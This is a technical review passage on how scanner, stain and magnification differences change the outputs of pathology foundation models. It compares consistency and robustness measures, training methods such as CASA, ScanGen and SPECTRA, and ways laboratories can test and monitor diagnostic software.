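Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned slides of 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines from five manufacturers at ×40, and once more at ×20 on one of the six. The task was to predict from the image whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which determines whether certain drugs are likely to work. They kept 224 specimens for testing. (The paper also introduces ScanGen, a training method against scanner differences; the figures below are for models trained without it.)

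They measured consistency with the coefficient of variation, or CoV. For each specimen, they took the model's outputs across the scanners, divided the standard deviation by the absolute value of the mean, and then averaged the result over all specimens:

CoV = average over specimens of (standard deviation of z across scanners / |mean of z across scanners|)

Here, z is the value behind the score, as before. A CoV of zero would mean that the scanner makes no difference.

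| Foundation model | AUC | CoV, six scanners | CoV, ×20 and ×40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 | 0.158 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 | 0.116 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 | 0.125 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.174 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 | 0.117 |

All five models gave noticeably different outputs for the same glass slide on different scanners. Changing the magnification on one scanner had a smaller effect. The method of combining patches also had an effect, and with three other methods, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of H-Optimus-0 across scanners ranged from 0.251 to 0.338.

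Carloni and colleagues also drew maps that place slides with similar features close together. For four of the models, the slides grouped by scanner. UNI's map showed no such grouping, but the model's outputs varied about as much as the others', so a feature map without scanner groups doesn't guarantee consistent outputs.

The CoV itself is hard to interpret, because dividing by the mean gives enormous weight to specimens near z = 0. In this invented example, a change of scanner always raises z by 0.2:

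| z on scanner 1 | z on scanner 2 | CoV | Flip at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.90 | 3.10 | 0.03 | no |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | no |
| −0.05 | 0.15 | 2.00 | yes |

A more accurate model usually has fewer specimens near zero, so it can have a lower CoV even if the scanner shifts its outputs just as much. This may explain some of H-Optimus-0's advantage.

The same property puts an upper limit on the share of specimens that flip. With two images per specimen, the CoV is below 1 if the two values of z have the same sign and above 1 if they have opposite signs. Each flip at a threshold of 0.5 therefore adds more than 1 to the sum of the CoVs, so the share of specimens that flip can't exceed the average CoV. If the models produce one z per slide, at most 11.6% of specimens flipped between ×20 and ×40 with UNI, and at most 17.4% with Prov-GigaPath. The true rates could be much lower.

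The limit is too loose to be useful for the six scanners. One scanner can disagree with the other five on a specimen with a CoV of only 0.45, so even H-Optimus-0's average CoV of 0.324 is consistent with disagreement on up to 72% of specimens.

### Published agreement that works as a fooling rate

A second study from Lunit, *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2025), directly counts changed results. It tested Lunit's own EGFR predictor, which averages several models and was trained on 11,894 slide images made on at least five types of scanner. The rescanned slides are apparently the same 323 specimens that Carloni and colleagues used. The study also included 101 specimens from another source, each scanned on a Philips and a Roche machine.

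They set one threshold in advance, at the level that found 90% of the mutations in a separate set of slides, and reported the percentage of specimens for which two scans of the same specimen gave the same result. Subtracting that percentage from 100% gives a fixed-setting fooling rate as a share of all specimens. The intervals in the table are rough calculations from the sample sizes.

| Comparison | Specimens | Same result | Fooling rate | 95% interval |
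|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×20 and ×40 on one scanner | 323 | 92.9% | 7.1% | 5 to 10% |
| Philips and Roche scanners | 101 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 5 to 16% |

These rates are for whole slides, so they already include any cancelling out between patches. They were measured without simulating changes or searching for a harmful setting. Since a mutation is either present or absent, each flip means that one of the two scans gave a wrong answer. The result therefore depended on the scanner or magnification used for about one specimen in 12, even though the predictor had been trained on varied scanners.

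Park and colleagues write that predictions from five of six scanners were consistent in 90.4% of cases. This could mean that at least five scanners agreed on 90.4% of the specimens, or that one particular group of five agreed on that share. Either way, at least one scanner gave a different result for at least 9.6% of specimens. That figure resembles a worst-case rate with a search budget of six, so it isn't comparable with the two rates in the table.

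Scores correlated at 0.94 between the two magnifications and 0.905 between the Philips and Roche scans, even though the fooling rate was 7 to 9%. Many other studies give only correlations or averages, which do not rule out a similar fooling rate. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (2023) reports that a commercial MSI test had the same AUC, 0.88, on two scanners, and that its scores correlated at 0.98. A patient's two scores differed by 0.01 on average, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.09. This is better agreement than Lunit's predictor showed, but a patient whose score is within a few hundredths of the threshold could still get a different result.

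Output seems to vary less between scanners on some tasks than on others. The tumour-outlining network in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* had average Dice scores between 82.9% and 84.6% on five scanners. Tumour outlines depend on large, obvious structures, whereas a mutation may leave only faint traces in the tissue. The outlines could still have changed a lot on a few slides without moving the average much.

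A prostate project may provide better figures for cancer diagnosis. According to its protocol, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the project will report the percentage of slides with conflicting predictions for each pair of scanners, which is the fooling rate over all slides. The project has 287 slides scanned on five machines and 503 on two.

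Neither Lin and colleagues nor the study with 30 hospital laboratories reports how many individual results changed with restaining. The second group is releasing its images, more than 1,200 of them, so other researchers could run a classifier on them and count the changes. The many pairs of slides would come from only 14 tumours, so a single borderline tumour could shift the rate of changed results by several percentage points.

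## Foundation models and training against stain and scanner changes

Any classifier built on a foundation model's features can pick up any traces of the source hospital that they carry. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) built PathoROB, a public benchmark that measures how strong these traces are, using patches from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Their paper, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, reports robustness deficits in all 20 foundation models tested.

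The peer-reviewed version came out in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute whose researchers took part, the hospital a patch came from could be predicted from the features with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate that hospital with healthy tissue.

### The robustness index

PathoROB's main measure looks at which patches have similar features. For each patch, software finds the k nearest neighbours, meaning the k patches with the most similar features. Suppose the patch shows tumour, comes from hospital A and has these ten neighbours:

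| Neighbour | Number | Role in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 4 | Ignored |
| Tumour, another hospital | 3 | Counts for biology (SO) |
| Benign, hospital A | 2 | Counts for the hospital (OS) |
| Benign, another hospital | 1 | Ignored |

The index leaves out neighbours that match in both respects or in neither, because they don't show which respect matters more. It adds up the other two counts over all patches:

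robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

This patch alone would give an index of 3/5, or 0.6. If a second patch has nine neighbours of the first type and one benign neighbour from its own hospital, the pooled index falls to 3/6, or 0.5, which means biology and hospital are equally strong.

The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) used an earlier version of the index with a break-even point of 1, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Only Virchow2 scored above 1 in the earlier version.

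### Why the index is not a fooling rate

The index compares different pieces of tissue from different hospitals. It doesn't measure whether one piece of tissue gets the same answer twice, and it doesn't involve a trained classifier.

Suppose a model describes each patch with two numbers. The first is 1 for tumour and 0 for benign tissue. The second is 0 for hospital A and 5 for hospital B. A tumour patch from A is then much closer to benign patches from A than to tumour patches from B, so the index is 0 if the neighbourhood includes the benign patches from A but no patches from B.

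A classifier that uses only the first number is still right every time, and rescanning A's slides on B's scanner flips none of its outputs (assuming the scanner causes the whole difference). But if all the benign training patches came from A and all the tumour patches from B, a classifier might use the second number instead. Rescanning would then flip its output for every patch from A, so the fooling rate would be 100% instead of 0%, even though the features and the index are the same.

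Even with a perfect index, a tiny shift in score can still flip the output for a patch near the threshold. The index is best read as a measure of how easily a classifier could learn to rely on which hospital a patch came from.

Real models show the same gap between features and outputs. Phikon-v2 has an index of 0.02 on PathoROB's lymph node patches, one of the lowest of any model, but it was among the best models in the benchmark by Yajnik and colleagues, which measures the classifier's output. The two tests also use different tasks and image changes, but a laboratory clearly can't substitute one for the other.

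The studies also appear to disagree about model size. The PathoROB team found that larger models trained on more diverse data did better, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. Yajnik and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness and the number of parameters (0.15 to 0.55, depending on the dataset), with no clear gain beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters. Both results may be right, because a model can have more parameters without being trained on slides from more laboratories.

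### A robustness margin for every patch

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out three weaknesses of the index. It counts neighbours but ignores their distance. Its single pooled score can hide a vulnerable group of patches. It also silently leaves out every patch whose neighbours are all of the ignored types.

The last problem is severe on the CAMELYON lymph node patches. The test uses 11 neighbours, but the first neighbour that counts typically appears at about rank 149. Only 10 to 46% of patches contribute to the index, depending on the model, so the index compares models on different patches.

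The replacement, CRoMa, keeps searching around each patch until it has found the five nearest patches with the same biology from other hospitals and the five nearest with different biology from the same hospital. It compares the average distances to the two groups and gives the patch a margin between −1 and 1, which is positive when the group with the same biology is closer. The table shows some of the results on CAMELYON.

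| Model | Robustness index | Patches that count in the index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of 0 or less | Tumour or normal, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.81 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% | 98.8% |
| CONCH | 0.66 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% | 97.1% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.84 | 38% | 0.19 | 9% | 98.3% |
| UNI2-h | 0.52 | 13% | 0.04 | 37% | 98.6% |
| UNI | 0.11 | 10% | −0.03 | 65% | 98.2% |
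| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | 17% | −0.21 | 93% | 95.4% |
| Hibou-L | 0.01 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% | 97.1% |
| DINOv2-B (trained on photographs) | 0.56 | 68% | 0.05 | 35% | 91.9% |

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but CONCH has many more patches with negative margins. For all 20 pathology models, the average margin of the worst tenth of patches was negative on all three datasets.

The accuracy column comes from a classifier that gives each patch the majority label of its nearest patches. Hibou-L does well there despite its very poor margin because most patches have close neighbours with the same biology from the same hospital. A new hospital has no patches in the training set, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how the model would perform there.

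The margin and the index rank models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.95), so the margin's main advantage is the detail it gives on individual patches. Grisi and colleagues report that models with a higher median margin lost less accuracy when a classifier could learn a hospital shortcut. This links the margin to outputs more closely than a map of features would, but the share of patches with a negative margin doesn't measure how often a classifier is fooled. For Virchow2, that share is 13%. The surroundings of these patches favour the hospital, but the classifier's output may never flip for most of them.

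The ranking also depends on the dataset. Midnight-12k ranked seventh on CAMELYON but first on the other two datasets. One of those two comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the only source of Midnight-12k's training slides.

### Normalisation: making the images alike

Stain normalisation does not require retraining the network, but it corrects only the colour differences its colour model describes. It does not correct differences in sharpness or compression between scanners, and a poor estimate of the dyes adds new errors.

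Batch correction makes a similar adjustment to the features. The simplest version subtracts each hospital's average, so that all hospitals have the same mean. It needs a reasonable number of patches from each hospital, including any new one. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections considerably reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and that performance still dropped between hospitals when stain normalisation and batch correction were combined.

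In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues conclude that correcting a model's output features removes only part of the difference between scanners. They plotted features of the same bowel tissue from seven scanners. The clouds of points had similar shapes but different positions, which suggested that subtracting a constant would align them. But after they fine-tuned the model, images from different scanners began to match about eight layers earlier in the network.

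### Random stain augmentation

Augmentation changes only the training slides, often by multiplying the amount of each dye by a random factor. The labels stay the same, so dye strength becomes less useful for predicting them.

Choosing how much to vary it is difficult. Hong tested two strengths on Camelyon17-WILDS, a version of the lymph node data split by hospital. The networks were trained on three hospitals, validated on a fourth and tested on a fifth. Accuracy at the test hospital was 80.4% with a strength of 0.05 and 88.4% with a strength of 0.2. A developer who has no slides from the new hospital can't know in advance which setting will work better there.

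### Adversarial augmentation with measured limits

Hong's own method, Calibrated Adversarial Stain Augmentation (CASA), takes five gradient steps on each batch to search for the stain that most increases the network's error, then trains on the result. It resembles REET's adversarial training, but its limits on the stain come from slides instead of a developer's choice.

To set them, Hong took 1,000 images from the training hospitals and estimated the dyes in each with Macenko's method. For every image, software measured the angle between its dye colours and the average colours, and how far its dye amounts departed from the average. Each limit is meant to cover at least 95% of images. Because 1,000 images show only roughly where the true 95% point lies, Hong adds a safety allowance:

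ε = √(ln(4/β) / 2n)

n is the number of images and β is the accepted risk that the limits are too narrow. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, ε is 0.047. The limits therefore sit at the 99.7th percentile of the measured values, and only about three of the 1,000 images fall outside each limit. This is why the limits are so wide that the search can remove almost all of a dye.

The paper says that a new hospital's stain will fall within each limit with at least 95% confidence. That doesn't follow from the formula, which assumes that new images come from the same mixture as the 1,000, and those came from only three hospitals. If hospitals differ at random, there is a one in four chance that a fourth hospital's typical stain will be further from the average than those of the other three. The limits are generous, so they may still be wide enough in practice.

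The table shows the average accuracy at the test hospital over five training runs with different random seeds, and the spread between runs. The last column shows the lowest accuracy in any group of test patches.

| Training method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CASA | 93.9% ± 1.6 | 84.9% ± 0.9 |
| Random dye amounts, strong | 88.4% ± 7.3 | 76.1% ± 13.5 |
| RandStainNA (random colours combined with normalisation) | 85.2% ± 6.7 | 57.6% ± 21.3 |
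| Random dye amounts, light | 80.4% ± 6.6 | 66.1% ± 10.3 |
| Macenko normalisation | 78.0% ± 14.7 | 46.0% ± 17.5 |
| Search for the stain that reduces error | 71.4% ± 12.7 | 43.2% ± 14.5 |
| Ordinary training | 63.9% ± 11.3 | 36.1% ± 9.4 |
| AdvST (search over general colour and contrast changes) | 56.4% ± 7.1 | 31.7% ± 14.9 |

CASA's gain over ordinary training is far too large to be chance, but its 5.5-point gain over strong random augmentation is less certain. If the spreads are standard deviations, the 95% interval for that gain is roughly −3 to 14 points. CASA's consistency is a better argument for it, because a developer who trains only once could get a much worse network with random augmentation.

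This comparison with random augmentation, which the REET experiment lacked, suggests that searching for harmful changes helps if the search is limited to plausible stains. AdvST also searches for harmful changes, but over general changes in colour, contrast and sharpness, and it was less accurate than ordinary training. All the networks were DenseNet-121, a fairly small convolutional network, trained from scratch and tested at one hospital. The results don't show how much CASA would add to a foundation model.

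### ScanGen: pulling two scans of one slide together

Contrastive training uses matched images instead of simulated changes. The network learns to produce similar features for two images of the same tissue and different features for images of different tissues.

ScanGen, the training method that Carloni and colleagues tested on their lung slides, leaves the foundation model unchanged and puts a small network between it and the classifier. Its loss is

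(1 − α) × d(same specimen, two scanners)² + α × max(0, r − d(two specimens, same scanner))²

The distance d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way. The first term pulls matched scans together. The second pushes different specimens apart until the distance between them is at least r. Without the second term, the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every slide the same features.

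With α = 0.2 and r = 1, if two scans of one specimen are 0.5 apart and scans of two specimens from the same scanner are 0.3 apart, the loss is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.30. If training changes these distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.016. Carloni and colleagues add this loss to the usual one for predicting the EGFR mutation, so the network has to keep the information that helps with that prediction.

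The study used 54 specimens for the matched scans and 1,144 other slides with known EGFR status. The table compares results on the 224 test specimens. CoV is the variation in output across six scanners, relative to the average output.

| Foundation model | AUC before | AUC with ScanGen | CoV before | CoV with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
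| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

Every model became more consistent between scanners, and none lost accuracy. The AUC gains are small for 224 specimens, but they are all in the same direction. The effect on consistency between magnifications varied more. The CoV between ×20 and ×40 rose from 0.174 to 0.193 for Prov-GigaPath but fell from 0.158 to 0.053 for Phikon. With a threshold of 0.5, at most 5.3% of Phikon's specimens can therefore flip, down from at most 15.8% before.

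A lower CoV across the six scanners is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. Training can lower the CoV just by adding the same amount to every output, which moves the outputs away from zero but leaves the AUC unchanged. Counting the results that change between scanners, at a threshold chosen separately for each model, would show how much of the improvement is real.

Training on three scanner types lowered the CoV across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The pair of Leica Aperio scanners appeared most often in the worst combinations, presumably because their images are too similar to add much variety to the training data.

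ScanGen must be retrained for each diagnostic task. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) also adds robustness losses to the task-specific model and reports less sensitivity to technical variation.

### Fine-tuning the foundation model itself

Two studies from 2026 change the foundation model itself, so every classifier built on it can benefit. In July, Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Their paper doesn't specify the loss function, the training images or how they made the training pairs, so other researchers can't repeat the work. They have released two of the models.

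The other study, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), describes its method, SPECTRA, in full. It uses matched patches from PLISM. At each step, the software picks two combinations of stain and scanner and the same 900 places in the tissue from each. For every patch in one set, the model has to find its partner among the 900 patches in the other. Leaving out some extra weights, the loss for one patch is

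−ln(e^(s/τ) / sum of e^(sⱼ/τ) over all 900 candidates)

s is the cosine similarity to the true partner, sⱼ is the similarity to candidate j, and τ is 0.07. If the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and all the others have 0.7, the loss is about 4.0, because 899 slightly worse candidates together outweigh one good match. If the others have 0.3, the loss falls to 0.16. All the candidates have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so the model can't find the partner by its colour cast and has to use the tissue.

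SPECTRA leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small add-on matrices that amount to less than 5% of the model's parameters. The best versions appeared after only 100 to 200 training steps. The researchers applied it to seven models, five of which are also among Filiot's ten. HEST measures how well gene activity predicted from tissue patches correlates with measured values.

| Model | Robustness index: original | Filiot | SPECTRA | HEST: original | Filiot | SPECTRA |
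|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.375 | 0.394 | 0.391 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.395 | 0.417 | 0.412 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.414 | 0.429 | 0.424 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.415 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.403 | 0.414 | 0.409 |

The agreement is reassuring because one of the two methods can be inspected. However, SPECTRA's developers used the robustness index to decide when to stop training, so its gains on that index somewhat overstate the improvement. The 41 combinations of stain and scanner that they kept out of training provide better evidence. The share of patches whose partner the models found among 256 candidates rose from 75–98% to over 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. The tissue was the same as in training, so this tests new stains and scanners but not new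 patients.

Performance on ordinary tasks improved modestly. Filiot and colleagues raised the average over 63 slide-level tasks from 54.9 to 56.6 points, and the average HEST correlation from 0.398 to 0.411. The 43% increase in overall performance they advertise is calculated from the models' ranks, not their scores. SPECTRA raised the average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks by 0.009 to 0.038, depending on the model.

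Filiot's fine-tuning also made all ten models lose less performance under THUNDER's pixel noise. Virchow2's drop shrank from 31.1 to 7.7 points. This hints that robustness to scanner changes and robustness to noise are connected, but the method is secret, so the training may have included something that protects against noise directly.

Matched slides may not be essential. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a similar small add-on with strong image augmentation and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the features (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*).

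None of these fine-tuning studies counts flips. The SPECTRA paper reports that calibration worsened for four of its seven models, so a laboratory that keeps its old threshold after switching to a fine-tuned model could see results change even though the features are more stable.

### Is a good feature extractor enough?

*A Good Feature Extractor Is All You Need for Weakly Supervised Learning in Histopathology* (2023) instead argues that stain normalisation and augmentation are unnecessary. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues trained more than 6,000 slide-level models on features from pretrained networks, with and without these steps. Leaving them out did not reduce performance, even on slides from external patient groups, and saved a lot of computation.

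Several later results support them. In the stain simulation by Schoenpflug and colleagues, the typical MSI model's output hardly changed under any of the four stains. Macenko normalisation made two endometrial cancer models worse. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found encouraging robustness in several foundation models without a special training loss, although a few training slides with varied stains helped. CASA's large gains don't contradict the 2023 study, because Hong trained a small network from scratch, on less varied slides than a foundation model is trained on.

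But the study shows only that normalisation and augmentation add little to a good extractor's average performance, which is a narrower claim than its title makes. The extractor may still be sensitive to stain and scanner differences, because these methods can fail to help even when the problem remains. With Lin's two staining batches, for example, Prov-GigaPath failed, and Macenko normalisation didn't fix the convolutional network's failure.

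Average AUC is also a poor measure of the remaining sensitivity to stain and scanner changes. According to the SPECTRA paper, Thiringer and colleagues (2026) compared identical slides on different scanners and found that calibration shifted while AUC stayed largely stable. Lunit's EGFR predictor changed its result for 7 to 9% of specimens despite being trained on varied slides.

The fine-tuning results are the strongest evidence against the idea that choosing a good extractor solves the problem. A few hundred steps on matched slides improved all seven models on slide-level tasks, so their pretrained features still had room to improve. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* likewise treats better encoders and explicit training for invariance as complementary. The 2023 advice to skip stain normalisation by default still looks reasonable for foundation models.

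### Can colour-blindness erase a diagnosis?

Some of the colour in a slide is diagnostic. Cancer nuclei often stain darker than normal ones because they contain more DNA, and a network that ignores how dark a nucleus is may lose that clue.

Some methods of handling stain variation can erase a real difference in darkness between tumour and benign nuclei. Suppose the nuclei in a tumour patch have an optical density of 1.2 and those in a benign patch from the same slide have 0.8. Normalising each patch separately would remove the difference by scaling both to the same reference, say 1.0. Using one scaling factor for the whole slide keeps the tumour nuclei 50% darker. Augmentation that scales the amount of stain across a whole patch also keeps the contrast between nuclei within that patch, but it trains the network not to rely on absolute darkness.

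Batch correction can also remove biological differences. If 80% of hospital A's patches are tumour but 20% of hospital B's are, part of the difference between the hospitals' averages comes from the tumour itself. On a feature that is 1 for tumour and 0 for benign tissue, subtracting each hospital's average moves A's tumour patches to 0.2 and B's benign patches to −0.2, which shrinks the gap between these two groups from 1 to 0.4.

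Contrastive training treats matched images as identical, so if they don't show the same cells, the model may learn to ignore small but real differences in tissue. This is a risk with PLISM, because its different stains are on neighbouring slices.

On TCGA-uniform, a cancer-type test from The Cancer Genome Atlas, SPECTRA lowered the score in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points across those 20. This is a warning sign, but the drop may be desirable. Each source code in that archive stands for one hospital and one cancer type, so a model can use a hospital's style as a clue to the cancer type, and removing the style removes that clue.

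It could also be lost biological information, and the paper says its experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. On PathoROB's balanced patches from the same archive, where hospital style doesn't help identify the cancer type, the share of nearest neighbours with the same cancer type still fell by 1 to 3 percentage points for every model, so a small loss of useful information seems possible. Testing the models on cancer types that each come from several hospitals, with separate hospitals for training and testing, would give a clearer answer.

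Filiot and colleagues argue that stain and scanner differences are mostly noise to a classifier, because their models improved on average after losing information about them. The average gains are evidence against a large loss of useful information, but they can hide worse performance on individual tasks. With SPECTRA, 42 of the 63 HEST results improved and 21 got worse, nine of them by more than the variation between training runs.

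A model can also be stable because it captures too little information from the image. DINOv2-B, which was trained only on photographs, had a better margin on CAMELYON than UNI or Phikon-v2, but it was the worst model in the table at distinguishing tumour from normal tissue.

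## What the sensitivity means for use in a pathology laboratory

Most of the fooling rates so far are for individual patches, but a laboratory reports a diagnosis for a whole slide or patient. Whether a flipped patch causes harm depends on how the software combines the patches, the direction of the flip, and whether a pathologist looks at the slide anyway.

### From flipped patches to a wrong slide result

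Even a low error rate per patch can produce many false detections on a whole slide. For example, if a hypothetical prostate slide without cancer is cut into a grid of 100 × 100 patches, and a slightly off stain gives each of the 10,000 patches a 0.5% chance of flipping from benign to tumour, the classifier will produce about 50 false detections on that slide.

The simplest rule flags a slide as suspicious if any patch is classified as tumour. Under this rule, practically every benign slide with this stain raises a false alarm. If patches flip independently, keeping false alarms to 5% of slides would require a false-positive rate of about 5 in a million patches.

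Another rule requires a cluster of tumour patches, such as a 2 × 2 block. Scattered flips form such a block on only about six slides in a million. Requiring just two touching patches would not be enough, because scattered flips form such a pair on 39% of slides. But real flips often occur together, in a fold or a blurred area. If the 50 flips all lie in a blurred area of 200 patches, about 40% of such slides contain a 2 × 2 block.

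The third rule is a weighted average, with weights that the network learns:

slide score = sum of (e^a × s) / sum of e^a

Here, s is a patch's tumour score and a is the attention the network assigns to it. Suppose ordinary patches have a = 0 and s = 0.02. A slide with a small tumour of six patches, each with a = 6 and s = 0.95, scores 0.20. A slide with fifty false detections instead, each with a = 4 and s = 0.55, scores 0.13. A threshold of 0.15 therefore separates the two slides.

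The table also includes the opposite error, in which a tumour patch flips to benign. The six tumour patches form a 2 × 3 block, and each has a 5% chance of flipping.

| Rule | False alarm, 50 scattered flips | False alarm, 50 flips in a blurred area | Small tumour missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tumour patch | always | always | practically never |
| 2 × 2 block | 6 in a million | about 40% | 10.6% |
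| Weighted average | no | no | 3.3% |

The cluster rule misses the tumour at twice the rate at which a single patch flips, because a flip in either of the two middle patches breaks up both possible blocks. The last column assumes that patches flip independently. If the whole tumour lies in a blurred area and all six patches flip together, every rule misses it.

With a weighted average, a slide result can change without any patch flipping. If a darker stain lowers the attention on the six tumour patches from 6 to 5, the slide score falls to 0.10 and the software misses the cancer, although all six patches still score 0.95. The MSI models of Schoenpflug and colleagues use learned weights of this kind, but apply them to patch features instead of patch scores. You therefore can't predict from patch fooling rates alone how often such a model's slide result will change.

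### Who notices the error

A false alarm costs the pathologist some time and perhaps an extra stain, but whether anyone notices a missed tumour depends on the workflow.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has limited this risk for two prostate products. With Paige Prostate, the pathologist reads the whole slide before seeing the software's result. Galen Second Read, which the FDA (2025) cleared in January 2025, rechecks cases that a pathologist has already called benign. If either product misses a tumour, the patient is no worse off than without the software, provided the pathologist read the slide as carefully as usual.

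Laboratories can also use a classifier to sort slides by risk. In *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025), a pathologist at the University of Texas Medical Branch describes using software from Ibex, the maker of Galen, to decide which prostate slides to look at before the late-morning deadline for ordering extra stains. Before the deadline she looks only at slides with a medium or high cancer score, but she reads every slide later. A flip to "low" would therefore probably cause a day's delay, whereas it could lead to a missed diagnosis in a laboratory where nobody read the low-scoring slides.

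### A test before use

The Texas department checked the prostate software on 318 of its own slides, 214 benign and 104 malignant, including very small cancers and benign look-alikes. The software rated 91% of the cancers as high probability and the rest as medium. It rated two benign slides as high.

This is a useful accuracy test, but the article mentions no repeat scans or altered images, so the test doesn't show whether a slide would get the same result if it were scanned again next month. The nine or so cancers rated medium would be good ones to rescan, since they are probably closest to the threshold.

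A laboratory could test stability as follows:

1. Record the dye strength, sharpness, JPEG quality and micrometres per pixel of several weeks of routine scans. These give the range to test.
2. Choose slides with a confirmed diagnosis, one per patient, and include plenty of small tumours and benign look-alikes.
3. Set separate limits for missed tumours and false alarms before seeing any results.
4. Scan every slide twice on the same machine with the same settings. This is the control.
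5. Scan the slides on every other machine in use. For some patients, cut three neighbouring slices, stain two in the same bath and the third in a different run.
6. Make altered copies of the images at the edges of the range, first with one change at a time and then with likely combinations, such as dark and slightly blurred. Include a copy that went through the same software at a neutral setting.
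7. Count the slides whose result changes, separately for each direction, and have a pathologist look at every one of them.

The number of slides a laboratory tests determines how low a flip rate it can confirm. If none of n cancer slides flips to benign, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If none of the 104 cancers in Texas flipped, a laboratory could rule out a rate above 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 300 cancers with no flips.

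Step 6 may be impossible with a commercial product. Galen Second Read and Paige Prostate both read iSyntax, the file format of one Philips scanner, so a laboratory can't easily save a blurred copy and feed it back in, and would need the manufacturer's help. Rescanning and restaining need only the glass slides and tissue blocks.

Paige tested its software on rescanned slides for its FDA submission. According to the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, operators scanned 71 slides three times on one scanner and once on each of three scanners. The summary reports how many slides the software got right every time, and readers can calculate the number of changed results from its counts.

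| Slides | Changed over three scans on one scanner | Changed across three scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 35 with cancer | 1 | 0 |
| 36 benign | 3 or 4 | 6 |

Six benign slides, or one in six, got different results across the three scanners (95% interval 8 to 32%). But about one in ten benign slides also changed result when the same operator rescanned them on the same machine, so differences between scanners may not explain all six changes. Each scanner also had its own operator, so the test can't separate the scanner's effect from the operator's.

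Nearly all the changes in output were false alarms, which is reassuring because about half of the cancer slides had tumours of 0.5 mm or less. But with only 35 cancer slides tested, their true flip rate could still be several per cent.

The study counts a slide as correct if the software gives the right class. A separate accuracy study with 311 cancer slides also required the software to mark the right location. In eight of the 17 misses it counted, the software had correctly classified the slide as suspicious but marked the wrong location. A laboratory should check the location too, because a false detection elsewhere on the slide can hide that the software no longer detects the tumour.

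### After a new dye, scanner or software version

Passing the test once isn't enough, since laboratories change their reagents and equipment. In the article by Albert, Matthew Hanna, who chairs the artificial intelligence committee of the College of American Pathologists (CAP), distinguishes two kinds of drift. A new record system can break a model so badly that staff notice at once. Small changes in staining, reagents or patients can shift it gradually, which is much harder to detect.

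Hanna's centre in Pittsburgh runs daily controls on a tool that measures antibody stains. For other models, including one that assists with prostate cancer, it checks monthly whether the output has drifted from the original. It also aims to check performance in practice at least every six months. Hanna says the field hasn't settled how, or how often, to check.

The material for the check should match the change:

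| Change | Material to test | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Stored images | Anything in the scanner or the stain |
| Scanner, its settings or a repair | Stored glass slides, scanned again | Changes in fresh staining |
| Dye, reagent or staining protocol | Fresh slices from stored tissue blocks | Little, but differences between slices add noise |

A laboratory that only reruns stored images will get identical results every month, even if its new slides are growing darker. Old glass slides are also an imperfect check because their stains fade, so a laboratory should replace them from time to time.

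A laboratory can also track the share of slides that the software flags, which takes little extra work. Suppose the software normally flags 25% of 100 prostate slides a day. Chance alone moves this share by about 4 points from day to day, so a rise to 30% on one day means little. When the share is averaged over 20 days, the chance variation falls to about 1 point, and the same rise would be clear. The real variation is larger because slides from one patient tend to get the same result. A rise could also come from a change in the patients rather than the software, so it should trigger a rescan test and not an immediate change of threshold.

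### Quality control, and the price of rejecting slides

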